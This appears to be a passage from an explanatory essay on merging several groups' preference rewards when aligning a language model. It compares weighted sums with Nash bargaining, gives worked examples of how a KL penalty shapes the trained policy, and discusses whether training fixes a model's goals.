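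Groups can also manipulate APPA's weights. If a group subtracts 0.1 from every score it reports, it still ranks the answers in the same order, but its weight relative to the other groups eventually grows to 2.7 times what it was.

Both evaluations test prediction more than conflicts over behaviour. The model is prompted to pick the options a typical group is more likely to choose, and the reward measures the match with predicted survey answers. The model may predict a country's opinions badly even if that country's citizens would not object to its advice.

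### Is the merged model one agent?

Training produces one model from one merged reward, so the result might be described as a single agent whose utility function combines those of the groups. By Harsanyi's theorem, an agent that obeys expected utility theory and never overrides a unanimous preference must maximise a weighted sum of the individual utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses the theorem to justify aiming for the sum of users' utilities when aligning language models.

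Any rule other than the weighted sum must violate one of the two conditions. Taking the minimum for each question violates unanimity. A model could maximise the expected value of the merged reward consistently, because that reward is an ordinary function of the answer, but in the two-question example the rule would reject a model that both groups want.

A bargaining rule applied to the groups' expected scores respects unanimity but gives up expected utility instead. Suppose X and Z are the only replies available, and the model may toss a fair coin between them. The toss gives each group an expected score of 0.5, so its Nash product is 0.25, while the product is zero for X and for Z. The Nash rule therefore ranks the toss above both replies. An agent that maximizes expected utility can't do this, because it values the toss at the average of its utilities for X and Z, which cannot exceed both.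 *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* uses this argument to prove that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions conflict with the expected-utility axioms. It notes that the conflict is well known and affects any bargaining rule that treats the parties symmetrically.

If the coin selects reply X, the Nash rule ranks tossing again above giving that reply, and the same happens after every toss. The paper concludes that an arbitrator should use a rescaled sum. A weighted sum also needs no fallback and is unaffected by the unknown constants in reward models.

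One argument for bargaining is that nobody has to decide how group 1's scores compare with group 2's, a decision that changed the weighted average's choice in the tripling example. Bargaining also protects a minority that might get its worst reply on question after question under a sum. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) similarly objects to plain sums because many slightly positive rewards can hide one that is unacceptably low. Someone may also value the coin toss itself because it gives both groups an equal chance, and would then have to reject the axiom.

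The server could combine the two approaches by letting groups bargain once, with the original model as the fallback, and keeping the weights that correspond to their agreement. Such weights exist because a model can randomise between replies, which makes the set of achievable expected scores convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of scores. With weights that make groups 1 and 2 count equally, for example, the weighted sum selects Y, as the Nash rule does. The averaged Gemma model would fail such a bargain because at least one country scored lower under it than under the original. Fixed weights would make later choices consistent, but those choices could differ from what the groups would agree to if the available replies changed. Bargaining once still seems better than bargaining afresh over every reply.

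#### The objective and the model's goals

Even a fixed weighted sum describes what the developer trained the model on, which may differ from any goal the model has. The penalty for moving away from the original model already separates the two. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under the full objective gives each reply a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(reward/β).

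Suppose the original model gives X, Y and Z with equal probability, and their weighted-average rewards are 0.70, 0.57 and 0.30. With β = 0.1, the trained model gives X 77% of the time, Y 21% and Z 1%. With β = 1, the figures are 39%, 34% and 26%. An agent that maximized only the merged reward would always give X.

Training can also stop short of this policy, and many goals would lead to the same replies. A model that had learned to give the majority's favourite would choose X, and so would one that had learned to maximise the weighted average. They would differ only where a minority felt strongly enough to outweigh the majority, as group 2 does when its scores are tripled. If training includes no such question, a perfect training score is compatible with either goal, or with no stable goal. Telling these apart would require giving the model new choices, including lotteries and changed menus,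 and checking whether a single set of weights explained all its answers. Srewa and colleagues instead measure how well a model's answers match each group's on held-out survey questions.
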